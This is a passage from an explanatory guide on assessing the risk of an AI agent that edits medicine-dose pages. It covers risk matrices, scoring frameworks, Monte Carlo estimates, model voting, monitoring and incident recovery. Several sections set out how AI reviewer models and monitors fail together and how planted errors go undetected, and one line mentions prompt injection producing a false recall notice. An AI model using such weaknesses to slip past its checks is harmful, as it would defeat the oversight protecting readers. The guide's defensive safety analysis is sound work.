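Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score each action that an agent proposes, such as submitting a form. A language model rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility, in each context where the dimension applies, and people can correct the ratings. The total is:

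γ = Σ<sub>d</sub> u<sub>d</sub> (Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c|d</sub> s<sub>c,d</sub>)

Here *s* is the rating for dimension *d* in context *c*, *p* is the weight of that context within the dimension, and *u* is the weight of the dimension. Dividing γ by the sum of the *u* weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100. Under the sample thresholds, software approves an action that scores below 30, applies safeguards to one that scores from 30 to 60, and refers one that scores above 60 to a person.

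This is a weighted average, so low scores on some dimensions can offset a high score on another. Suppose publishing a dose scores 0.9 for harm to readers, 0.6 for reversibility, 0.1 for consent and 0 for privacy, all with equal weight. The total is 40. If the team adds two dimensions that don't apply to the agent and scores both at 0, the total drops to 27 and the software approves the edit. AURA also measures how unevenly the risk is spread across dimensions. This edit would score 71 out of 100 on that measure, which should prompt a review of the outliers, but a team that used only the sample thresholds would not see the warning.

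The same thing happens in Satta Chiris and Mishra's example, where a web agent is about to sign a user up for an account. Consent scores 0.80, but the total is 58, just below the level that would bring in a person. This constructed example is their only case, and they don't compare any scores with real harm. They also accept that language models alone can't evaluate risk reliably in most contexts.

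*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) prevents low scores from diluting a high one. An assessor rates the whole agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the reversibility of its actions and its "blast radius", meaning how many people it could harm. A single 3, or full autonomy, puts the agent in the high-risk tier. Otherwise, any score of 2 makes it medium risk. The framework also includes an average, but this cannot change the tier, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3.

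Under these rules the guidance agent is high risk, because anything public-facing scores 3 for blast radius. An agent that posted the opening hours of public parks would also be high risk. The tier may be a reasonable guide to how much oversight an agent needs, but the agency can't use it to decide whether to work on wrong doses or missing warnings first.

Liu and colleagues describe their example scores as illustrative and admit that users may interpret the dimensions differently. One of their own scores shows that this can change an agent's risk level. They rate an agent that makes purchases and payments as 1 for authority to act, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory", so the agent is classed as medium risk. The rubric gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions, which would make the agent high risk.

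Newer scoring systems have similar gaps in their evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026) proposes a study of whether its ratings of agents predict what happens in operation, but nobody has carried it out yet. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes that raters reach agreement of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect, before anyone uses a score to decide on deployment. The health agency could easily check agreement by having two people rate the same hazards separately. Strong disagreement would show that the score depends on who gives it. Agreement wouldn't prove the ratings right, since both people could share a mistaken idea of how parents use the page.

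### Cox's critique and a reversed ranking

Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an older version of the US military matrix. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both kinds of leak count as frequent, but the first is rated a medium risk because each leak has negligible severity, while the second is rated high. Yet the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

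The same thing can happen to an agency that ranks errors by multiplying numbered bands. Suppose it uses these:

| Band | Errors per year | Readers misled by each error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | Under 10 |
| 2 | 0.1–1 | 10–100 |
| 3 | 1–10 | 100–1,000 |
| 4 | 10–100 | 1,000–10,000 |
| 5 | Over 100 | Over 10,000 |

Hazard A is a wrong opening time for a large vaccination centre. It happens twice a year and misleads 150 readers each time. Hazard B is a wrong opening time for a small clinic. It happens 500 times a year, across many clinics, and misleads nine readers each time. (These figures are invented too.)

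| | Likelihood band | Severity band | Product | Readers misled per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 3 | 3 | 9 | 300 |
| Hazard B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4,500 |

A gets the higher score, although B misleads 15 times as many people. An even smaller hazard, such as an error that happened twice a year and misled 12 readers each time, would also outrank B. It would score 3 × 2 = 6 for misleading 24 readers a year.

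This happens because the bands are logarithmic, so moving up one band means roughly ten times as many errors or readers. If A became ten times as frequent, its score would rise by three points, from 3 × 3 to 4 × 3. For a hazard in the lowest severity band, the same tenfold increase adds only one point. To multiply two numbers using their logarithms, one adds the logarithms, because multiplying them gives a result with no useful meaning.

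Adding the bands gives 3 + 3 = 6 for A and 5 + 1 = 6 for B, so the two hazards now tie instead of being ranked in reverse. In the middle bands, 2 to 4, a sum of 6 can mean anything from 100 to 10,000 readers a year, and a sum of 5 anything from 10 to 1,000. Hazards with neighbouring sums can still be in the wrong order, by up to a factor of ten, but hazards whose sums differ by two or more can't be. These limits don't apply to the top and bottom bands, because they are open-ended. The likelihood band would be 5 whether the agent made 101 errors or an error in every one of its 10,400 edits. Band 1 would include both an error expected every 11 years and one expected once in 10,000 years.

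The car industry's ISO 26262 effectively adds its ranks. The car that accelerates by itself in city traffic was rated severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 2. These add up to 9, which corresponds to integrity level C.

The direction of the numbering can also matter. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked at 30 papers that used matrices, and in five of them the lowest number meant the worst risk. If the agency numbered its bands that way, A would still score 3 × 3 = 9 and B would score 1 × 5 = 5, but B would come first because a lower score would now mean a worse risk.

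A better choice of colours can't fully solve the problem. On a grid of frequency against harm, hazards with the same expected harm lie on a downward curve, while the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains Cox's proof, shows that the curves must therefore cut through cells. Cox asked only that every red risk be larger than every green one, that a small change never turn green straight into red, and that equal risks have the same colour as far as possible. These conditions alone force the whole bottom row and left column to be green and prevent any cell in the next row or column from being red.

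Few safety engineers would accept that result, because it means rating the rarest disasters green however many people they kill. This happens because the lowest likelihood band starts at zero and so includes events that practically never happen. The Australian Government's matrix for AI breaks Cox's conditions by rating a rare, severe outcome as medium and an unlikely, severe one as high. That seems sensible for a public agency, but it means the levels don't consistently follow expected harm.

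Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, using the matrix can be worse than choosing at random. The hazards from an agent that edits a large website are likely to follow this pattern, because most sites have a few popular pages and many that hardly anyone reads.

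### What matrices are still good for

Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a quick way for a group to get results in a workshop and present them. Talbot accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. A matrix also gives a pharmacist and a web editor a reason to discuss why one of them chose "major" and the other "minor", and a place to record the answer. These benefits come from the discussion and the notes, so the agency could keep both and leave out the multiplication.

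*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Matrices were not always easier to understand than a paragraph of text, but people did better when the labels showed how steeply the scale rose, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. For the agency's bands, the labels could be 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Multiplying these labels has the same effect as adding the ranks, so A and B would tie at 10,000.

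Colours can also influence which safeguard people choose. According to a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu, people prefer to move a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people are the most likely to do so. A manager might therefore pay to turn a yellow hazard green when the same money would prevent more harm if spent on reducing a red hazard that would still be red afterwards.

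An agency can also check whether its matrix works. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) offers a way to evaluate weather warnings issued from a matrix. Krisper warns that years may pass between an assessment and the event it predicted, by which time the assessors may have left. An agent that makes 200 edits a week gives much faster feedback. After three months, the agency could compare the number of errors it found in each cell with the number it had expected.

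### Ranges and expected loss

Krisper would replace matrices with quantities throughout. The simplest quantity is *expected loss*, which a probabilistic risk assessment calculates by multiplying frequency by harm. It is 300 readers a year for A and 4,500 for B. When the team is unsure of the numbers, it estimates a range for each and has a computer draw random values from those ranges thousands of times, a method called *Monte Carlo simulation*.

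Suppose the team is 90% sure that the agent will publish between one and ten wrong doses a year. It is also 90% sure that each will lead, on average, to between 40 cases of an upset stomach, if the pharmacist finds it in four days, and 900, if it stays up for 90. If both ranges are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the results look like this:

| Cases in a year | Chance of exceeding this number |
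|---|---|
| 100 | 94% |
| 600 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 4% |

A graph of this table is called a *loss exceedance curve*. The average is about 1,200 cases, twice the middle value, because a few very bad results raise it.

This method shows how much a safeguard would reduce the risk. If a pharmacist checked every dose before publication and caught 90% of the errors, the average number of cases would fall to about 120, and the chance of more than 1,000 cases would drop from 33% to about 1%. In a matrix, the same safeguard might move the hazard down one cell or not at all.

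The simulation's results are only as good as the ranges put into it, and Leveson considers likelihood impossible to predict accurately for most new systems. Leveson suggests keeping the matrix but rating the strength of the possible controls instead of likelihood. That would suit hidden instructions in a notice, because the agency has no meaningful rate for them to put in a simulation. For accidental errors that the agency can count, it would be better to keep using likelihood.

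Expected loss also treats 1,000 errors that each affect one person the same as one error that affects 1,000 people. Some people would consider the single error worse because it could overwhelm a hospital. The agency can set a separate limit for large events to address this.

### Deciding what is acceptable

No formula can determine how much risk is acceptable. Even with a loss exceedance curve, somebody has to choose a limit, such as at most a 10% chance that more than 1,000 children get an upset stomach in a year. The agent without a pharmacist, for which the chance is 33%, would exceed that limit.

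The agency should set its limits before anyone scores a hazard. Otherwise, people who want to launch the agent can adjust the limit or the score until it passes. The temptation can be considerable, since according to Krisper, a car part that drops from integrity level D to C takes half as much development effort. The agency should also fix the boundaries between bands in advance, because Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that small changes to them could change the ranking a lot.

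A single cutoff can still make a severe hazard acceptable and a minor one unacceptable. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, a hospital team did not accept failures with a risk priority number of 100 or more. Under that rule, a failure with severity 10, occurrence 3 and detection 3 would score 90 and be acceptable, while one with severity 2, occurrence 8 and detection 7 would score 112 and be unacceptable. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, adds minimum risk classes so that low autonomy or close human oversight can't make a system look safer than it is. The health agency could send every hazard that might kill someone to the medical director, whatever its score.

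Meeting the limit is not always enough. Khlaaf wants developers to show that they have dealt with risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase from British safety law. British courts take it to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A pharmacist who spent 173 hours a year checking every dose change would prevent about 1,080 cases, or one for every ten minutes of work, which is easy to justify. A second pharmacist who caught 90% of the remaining errors would prevent another 108 cases, or one for about every hour and a half of work. It is debatable whether that is disproportionate, and the answer would be different if the harm were liver failure.

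A named person with the authority to stop the agent should then accept the residual risk. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework that uses trading and credit systems as examples, the head of the business line scores an agent's possible impact and the chief risk officer countersigns. The second signature is useful because the head of the business line usually benefits from the agent. Liu and colleagues suggest that high-risk agents may need approval from the board. For the guidance agent, the record should show who accepted which risk, when, and for which version of the operating envelope.

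The impact score in *Recursive Governance* measures "financial or operational harm", so harm to the public might count only if it also harms the company. At the health agency, the staff save time while parents and children bear most of the risk. A surgery patient signs a consent form, and a miner knows that the job is dangerous and gets paid for it, but a parent who opens the dose page hasn't agreed to any risk and probably doesn't know that an agent edited the page.

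The agency can't ask every reader for consent, and if each reader had a veto, the agency could never publish anything. Leaving old doses online also puts readers at risk without their consent. A fairer test is whether the agent makes readers safer. If human editors published five wrong doses a year and the agent published three, most readers would have good reason to prefer the agent. If the agent published eight, the money it saved would be a poor justification for the extra errors, even if the agency spent it on something worthwhile.

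The total can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. The three wrong doses might all be on pages that the charity translates, which would leave recent immigrants worse off than before. The agency should so set a limit for each group of readers as well as for the total, and ask people from the groups most at risk to comment on the limits before the medical director signs.

The agency could also put a note on each page saying that an agent edited it, whether a pharmacist checked the dose, and whom to call with questions. Some parents would then check the dose elsewhere. But many worried parents won't read the note, and reading it doesn't mean consenting to the risk, so the agency shouldn't accept a higher risk because the note is there.

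## Choosing safeguards and keeping the assessment current

The invented health agency now has to choose safeguards for the hazards that exceed its limits. Under MIL-STD-882E, the military standard behind Khlaaf's severity scale, safety engineers first try to design the hazard out, then to make it less likely or less severe, then to add protective devices, then alarms. They rely on signs, procedures and training last. In this order, measures that work without anyone's attention rank higher. A guard over a saw blade, for example, protects even a tired worker who overlooks the warning sign.

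### Remove, limit, check, warn

For information, the agency can remove the agent's ability to create the hazard, limit the damage, check the agent's work, or warn readers. Each option has a cost, shown here with invented figures:

| Safeguard | For the guidance agent | Cost to its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Take away write access, so that the agent only lists the pages a notice affects | People make all 10,400 edits, which takes about 3,500 hours a year at 20 minutes each |
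| Limit | Let the agent only draft doses; publish large changes in stages; keep every old version | Urgent changes wait for a person or for the next stage |
| Check | Have software compare each page with its notice; send dose changes to a second reviewer | A pharmacist spends 173 hours a year on doses, and false alarms delay correct pages |
| Warn | Tell readers that a dose has changed, or that an agent edited the page | The agent loses no speed, but readers may start to doubt correct pages |

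The agency could remove the agent's write access to the dose tables alone, since removing all write access would leave the agent saving it little work. People would then make the 1,040 dose changes a year, which would take about 350 hours, and the agent would still make 90% of its current edits. This would prevent the agent's errors in the dose tables, but people make errors too, so the agency should first look up how often its editors used to publish wrong doses.

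Limits are useful for large changes. If a notice renames a medicine on 60 pages, the agency could publish five and hold the rest for a day. A misreading would then damage five pages instead of 60, but 55 pages would be out of date for a day longer. An editor can quickly repair a page by restoring an old version, as long as they check that it doesn't contain a withdrawn dose.

Checks come third because they work only when a person or a program notices the error, and people who review agents often miss errors. Software checks more consistently but raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of edits, the web editors would have to look at ten extra pages a week.

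For some hazards, the only possible safeguard is a warning. When a syrup becomes weaker, the agency can't remove the old, stronger bottles from people's kitchens, but it can add a line next to the new dose telling parents to check the strength on the label. A general statement that pages may contain errors is much less useful, because it doesn't tell parents what to do.

### How much risk two checks leave

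The clean test of 300 edits could not rule out a 1% error rate, so a cautious team starts from 104 material errors a year. Suppose software compares each page with its notice and misses 10% of the errors, which leaves about ten. A reviewer then checks every page and also misses 10% overall. The residual risk depends on whether the two checks miss the same errors:

| Of the errors that the software missed, the reviewer misses | Errors that reach readers in a year |
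|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 |
| Half | About 5 |
| All | About 10 |

The first row is correct only if the checks fail independently. They often don't, because the software and the reviewer may both use a superseded notice, or both struggle with a badly scanned table. When a single cause defeats several safeguards, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. For the same reason, a power station shouldn't keep both of its emergency generators in a basement that can flood.

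The *beta factor* is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies it to AI systems that review other AI systems. In one of its calculations, a reviewer misses 10% of faults, and about 46% of those misses have a shared cause. The chance that *k* such reviewers all miss a fault is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*rᵏ*

where *c* is the chance that the shared cause defeats them all, here 0.046, and *r* is the chance that each one misses the fault for reasons of its own, here about 0.057. Two such checks would let through 5.1 of the agency's 104 errors. A third would reduce this only to 4.8, and 100 checks would still let through 4.8. The agency would gain more by removing the shared cause, for example by having the software fetch the notice from the regulator itself instead of using the agent's copy.

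To measure the overlap, the agency can send the same planted errors through both checks and count the ones that both miss. Fifty planted errors are too few, because two checks that jointly miss 5% of errors would still catch all 50 between them about 8% of the time. With 200, the agency should expect about two joint misses if the checks are independent and about ten if the second check misses half of what the first missed.

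### Voting among models

Asking several language models the same question and taking the majority answer is a cheap way to add checks. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make an ambitious case for this method in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system splits a job into small tasks and gives each task to five models or copies of models. It groups similar answers and picks one from the largest group. If that group has less than 60% of the votes, the system asks for more answers, up to 13 in total.

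By one calculation, models with a 5% error rate would be wrong on about 0.11% of tasks with five votes per task, and on 3.4 tasks per million with 13 votes. The lower rate is the target of Six Sigma, a quality standard from manufacturing. At that rate, the guidance agent would make one error in 28 years.

These figures depend on the models making errors independently. Patel and colleagues present them as results from three business uses, but they state in their appendix that the error rates follow directly from the binomial formula, which assumes independence. That formula actually gives 1.0 per million for 13 votes. Testing would require about 880,000 tasks without an error to support a rate of 3.4 per million.

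Patel and colleagues also give a formula for models that share some errors:

error rate of the vote = (1 − *ρ*) × (rate if independent) + *ρ* × (rate of one model)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the models' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. They put it at about 0.08 for models from different families. The vote would then be wrong on about 0.4% of tasks (0.08 × 5%), and the guidance agent would make 42 errors a year. Patel and colleagues say that 11 votes could reach the Six Sigma target with a correlation of up to 0.99, but this seems to be an algebra mistake. By their own formula, 11 votes miss the target even with no correlation, and 13 votes reach it only if the correlation is no more than about 0.00005.

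Cutting errors from 5% to 0.4% would still be worthwhile, but other studies have found much higher correlations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how one text relates to another, including whether it supports or contradicts it. This resembles checking a page against its notice. The average correlation between their errors, *ρ*, was 0.39. A panel of *k* models is equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, so these nine counted as about 2.2. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

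People also disagree about many of Kohli's items, so models would probably do better on doses. But if the correlation were 0.39 for the guidance agent's work, Patel's formula would give about 200 errors a year, compared with 520 for a single model that is wrong 5% of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model scored 90.5%. The models had to answer from memory, so gaps in what they had learned may explain much of the overlap in their errors. An agent that is given the right notice has less need to rely on memory.

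Better models will not necessarily be more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers up to 349 models, reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77.

Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. Voting cannot fix those errors, because no model gave the right answer. The agency should therefore count joint misses directly.

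Models that make different errors can still share a faulty input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) calculates that when three reviewers decide by majority, a fault in the material they all retrieve raises the vote's failure rate on unsafe tasks from 0.7% to 96.7%. If the guidance agent's search returned a superseded notice, three models could all correctly confirm that the page matched it.

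The experiment closest to the guidance agent's work comes from Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. Three models read official European pages about chemicals and extracted the hazard statements, such as that a substance is toxic if swallowed. Each model saw nine substances ten times:

| | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 |
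| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 |

The vote protected well against the two weaker models but did no better than the best one. It would be most useful to an agency that didn't know which model was best, though a test of how well the vote worked would usually also reveal the best model.

Tunctürk and colleagues add that the vote-counting software can also fail. If it failed on 5% of requests, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. Patel's vote counter groups answers with similar text, so it counts "$5M" and "$5,000,000" as the same answer. It might also group "5 ml every four hours" with "5 ml every six hours". For doses, the software should compare the numbers exactly.

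Some evidence supports voting. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among independently trained models can be a good check, provided their errors differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose groups of five models whose writing differed most in structure. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, a small but real improvement on the 12.7 from other groups of similar ability.

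The agency could also change the voting rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that shared errors can change which threshold is best when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections aren't equally harmful. Publishing a wrong dose is usually worse than delaying a right one, so the agency could hold a page if even one model votes against it. Agreement among the models shouldn't replace the pharmacist's check, because the models may all be wrong.

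Checks that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same errors. Software can compare the numbers, a model can look for missing warnings, and a pharmacist can judge whether the dose makes sense for a child. A misprint in the notice could still get past the first two and perhaps the third. To catch it, the agency needs either a second source, such as a standard reference book on medicines, or a rule that holds any dose that has changed by more than half.

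### When an assessment expires

An assessment holds only for the operating conditions it covers. An agent's overall error rate is an average over different kinds of work, so it can change when the mix of work changes, even if the agent stays the same. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore estimate a failure rate for each kind of input and weight it by how common that input is in real use.

Suppose the guidance agent gets 0.5% of dose changes and 0.05% of other edits wrong (these figures are also invented). When dose changes are a tenth of its edits, it makes about ten errors a year. If the regulator then revises hundreds of doses and dose changes rise to 40% of its edits, the agent makes about 24 errors a year, even though its model and instructions haven't changed.

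These changes should trigger at least a partial reassessment:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | All measured error rates, including those of checks that use the model | The tests, and the measurement of shared misses |
| New instructions or memory notes | Error rates for the edits they affect | Tests of those edits |
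| A new tool or permission | The list of hazards | The hazard search around that tool |
| A new data source | The match between test notices and real ones | Tests with the new notices, and tests of known attacks |
| New readers or new copies of the pages | Severity, and the ability to recall an error | The reach and persistence figures, and a trial recall |
| More edits, or more work for the reviewer | The yearly number of errors, and the reviewer's catch rate | The yearly totals, and a new round of planted errors |
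| A missing or weakened safeguard | Residual risk | The decision to accept that risk |
| An error that matches no listed hazard | The completeness of the list | The hazard search |

The team doesn't need to redo the whole assessment after every change. After correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions, it might just rerun a small set of tests, but switching to a new model requires much more. The agency should also set a date for a full review, since small changes can add up even when none of them seems important.

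The agency may not notice the first change in the table. Tunctürk and colleagues identified two of their models by general names without a dated version, so the provider could replace the model behind the name. The health agency's vendor could do the same. The agency should ask the vendor for a dated version and notice of any change, and could also run the same 30 test notices every night. If the error rate were 10%, the test would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one error. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be only about 26%, so the agency could still miss a moderate decline.

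### Updating the likelihood

Once the agent is in use, the agency can combine its test results with what it learns from live edits. In Bayesian updating, the team starts from a *prior*, a statement of what it believes before seeing any data, and adjusts it as results come in. A uniform prior treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *f* errors in *n* edits, the average estimate is then

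(*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After 300 test edits without an error, this gives an estimate of 1/302, or 0.33% per edit, which is 34 errors a year. During the next 13 weeks the agent makes 2,600 live edits, and staff find three errors. With three errors in 2,900 edits, the estimate falls to 4/2,902, or 0.14% per edit. That is about 14 errors a year before any checks, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 31.

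Staff found three errors in 2,600 edits, but the estimate still fell because that rate is much lower than the rates the clean test could rule out. If the two checks described earlier let through 5% of errors, about two errors would reach readers every three years.

The count of three errors must include any that the checks caught before publication, and the 2,600 edits should all be ones that somebody checked. If the pharmacist checked only doses, the count does not cover missing warnings elsewhere.

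Staff miss some of the agent's errors even on the pages they check. If they catch 90%, the three errors they found suggest that the agent made about 3.3, and the estimate rises to 16 a year. If they catch only half, the agent probably made six, and the estimate rises to 25 a year. If an agency stopped checking, it would find no errors, and its estimate would keep falling even if the agent was no more accurate.

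As with the clean test, edits that come from the same few notices are not independent evidence. Tunctürk and colleagues had this problem with their 267 usable runs on nine substances, which they say are equivalent to between 9 and 267 independent tests. They put the best model's failure rate between 0.05% and 3.6% when they counted each run separately, but the upper end rose to 34% when they counted substances instead.

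A model change weakens the old evidence because, as Laban and colleagues found, error rates differ widely between models. The team could discard the old results or give them less weight. If it gives them a tenth of their original weight, the three errors in 2,900 edits count as 0.3 errors in 290, and the estimate rises from 14 to 46 errors a year. The higher estimate reflects the agency's greater uncertainty about the new model, not evidence that it is worse. After 300 new tests without an error, the estimate falls to 23.

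No formula determines whether a tenth is the right weight. A higher weight might be right for a small update from the same vendor, and a weight of zero for a different vendor's model. The team should choose the weight before it sees the results, as it should with its limits on risk.

### Monitoring an agent in use

Updating the assessment depends on somebody finding the errors, but automatic monitoring can produce far more warnings than people can read. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, June 2026) uses ideas from FMEA to sort these warnings by severity. The most serious warnings stop the system, the next level goes to a person, the third is sampled occasionally, and software handles the rest.

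They tried this on an agent that processed financial documents of fictional companies. The agent had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the part meant to compare documents received nothing to compare. Over 220 runs, the monitors produced 10,453 warnings. The sorting rules sent 10,210 of them to automatic tracking and 243 to people.

The saving in work is smaller than it looks because 220 of the 243 warnings came from a fault in the simulation. The simulation counted hidden computer files as documents, so the monitor reported in every run that half of the documents were missing. Without those warnings, only 23 were left for people to investigate. The monitors' designers had also set the severity of each type of warning in advance, so the small number doesn't show that the sorting picked out the most serious problems.

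Boston and colleagues also planted one error in each of 100 sets of documents, such as a wrong total or the wrong supplier. The monitors gave the same pattern of warnings for these sets as for the clean ones. The researchers explain that the two defects masked everything else, and conclude that organisations should start monitoring early and repair such defects first. This seems sensible, but they haven't yet shown that the monitors would find the planted errors after the repairs.

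The guidance agent needs two kinds of monitoring. Software can check for process faults, such as a page without a link to its notice, a dose table that differs from the text, or a notice that stays in the queue for more than a day. A page can give the wrong dose without triggering any of these monitors, so the pharmacist still needs to compare randomly chosen pages with their notices. The agency can test its monitors by planting errors, as Boston and colleagues did. If a monitor gives the same warnings with and without the planted errors, the agency shouldn't count it as a safeguard against false content.

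### Correcting the record after an incident

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The title uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". The document lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, covering five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

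The federal recommendations are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to organisations that use such agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models.

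The definition of an incident reflects this purpose. It requires an agent to take significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions must compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An accidental copying error on a page that the guidance agent is allowed to edit would probably not qualify. Nor would a false recall notice produced through prompt injection, because the definition treats an attacker's hidden text as an instruction. The health agency therefore needs a wider definition, such as any published page that its notice does not support.

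Much of the preparation carries over. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, building a way to stop it quickly, agreeing on severity scores in advance, and running drills. They also recommend a way for outsiders to report problems, which matters a lot for public information because a nurse or a parent may spot a wrong dose before the agency does. They define near-misses as well as incidents. At the agency, a wrong dose that the pharmacist catches before publication would be a near-miss, and staff should record it because it counts towards the agent's error rate.

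The biggest difference is in recovery. That practice concerns containing the agent before it resumes work, but the health agency also has to correct what the agent published. For a wrong dose, its plan could be:

1. Publish the dose from the notice in force, instead of just restoring the previous version.
2. Stop the agent from editing doses, but let it continue with other pages if the cause seems limited to doses.
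3. Save the agent's log, the notice it read, and the versions of its model and instructions.
4. Search for other pages with the same cause, such as every dose that came from a notice with neighbouring columns.
5. Contact everyone known to copy the page, and check that their copies have changed.
6. Put a dated correction on the page. It should give the wrong dose, how long it was online, and what parents who followed it should do.
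7. Fix the cause, test the fix on new notices, and only then let the agent edit doses again.

Without the sixth step, a parent who wrote down the old dose has no way of learning that it was wrong. The step is easy to skip because the page has already been fixed and issuing a correction is embarrassing.

The agency can expand its trial recall, which covers only the fifth step, into a drill of the whole plan, and time each step to see which one most needs work.

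## A published assessment examined, Singapore's fact-checking agent

The health agency is invented, so it can't show how real assessors use the methods. Organisations rarely publish a complete assessment of an agent, but GovTech Singapore, which builds the Singapore government's digital services, did so in its guide *For AI Developers*. The guide assesses a fact-checking agent that GovTech's own staff had developed, and gives a score and a reason for each of 35 risks. The agent can't delete files, spend money or publish anything, so most of the harm it could do would come from someone believing a wrong verdict.

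### How the framework works

The assessment follows GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC) of July 2025, which starts from what an agent can do. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* defines a *capability* as an action together with the tool or resource that makes it possible, so an agent with search software but no network connection lacks the capability to search the internet. Assessing capabilities takes less effort than assessing each tool separately, because many search tools carry much the same risks and new ones keep appearing.

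A development team then takes four steps:

1. List the capabilities of the whole system. If one agent out of six can search the internet, the system can.
2. Look up the risks that come with each capability, add the *baseline risks* that every agent has, and score each one from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Drop the risks that fall below a threshold.
3. Choose controls (safeguards) for the risks that are left.
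4. Describe the residual risks and decide whether they are acceptable.

In effect, this is a checklist whose contents depend on the agent, and it would suit the invented guidance agent fairly well. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) includes a capability called official communication, which means publishing in an organisation's name without human oversight. Its risks include making inaccurate statements and misleading readers about whether a person wrote the text. A team at the health agency would therefore identify the wrong dose as a hazard sooner than it would with a list of security threats.

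The scores have these meanings in GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams*, slightly shortened here:

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss of over $1 million, major irreversible harm to people, or criminal liability | Almost certain; happens regularly in similar systems |
| 4 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million, some reversible harm to people, or major damage to reputation | Likely; seen in comparable systems |
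| 3 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000, or minor reversible harm such as stress | Possible under certain circumstances |
| 2 | Loss of under $10,000, no harm to people, limited frustration | Unlikely but possible |
| 1 | Minimal consequences | Rare |

The impact column doesn't include false information, so an assessor has to restate a wrong verdict as financial loss, injury or reputational damage before scoring it. Organisations may adjust the scale, and one that runs a fact checker should probably add a line for false information.

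The framework has changed since 2025. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* now lists 46 risks and 88 controls, and GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* names "misrepresentation" as a hazard, which includes uncorrected errors that lead to more errors. The fact-checker example seems out of date, since it still uses the 2025 categories and an older threshold rule. Examples easily become inconsistent with a register. Khoo and colleagues, for instance, list ten relevant risks for a hypothetical research agent and number two of them 53 and 54, but the register in the same paper ends at 46.

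### The fact checker and its scores

The fact checker consists of six agents. A Planner coordinates the work. An Answer Decomposer breaks the user's text into separate claims, and a Check-worthy Assessor decides which need checking. A Web Searcher and an Internal KB Searcher look for evidence online and in an internal knowledge base. An Evidence Assessor weighs the evidence and gives a verdict.

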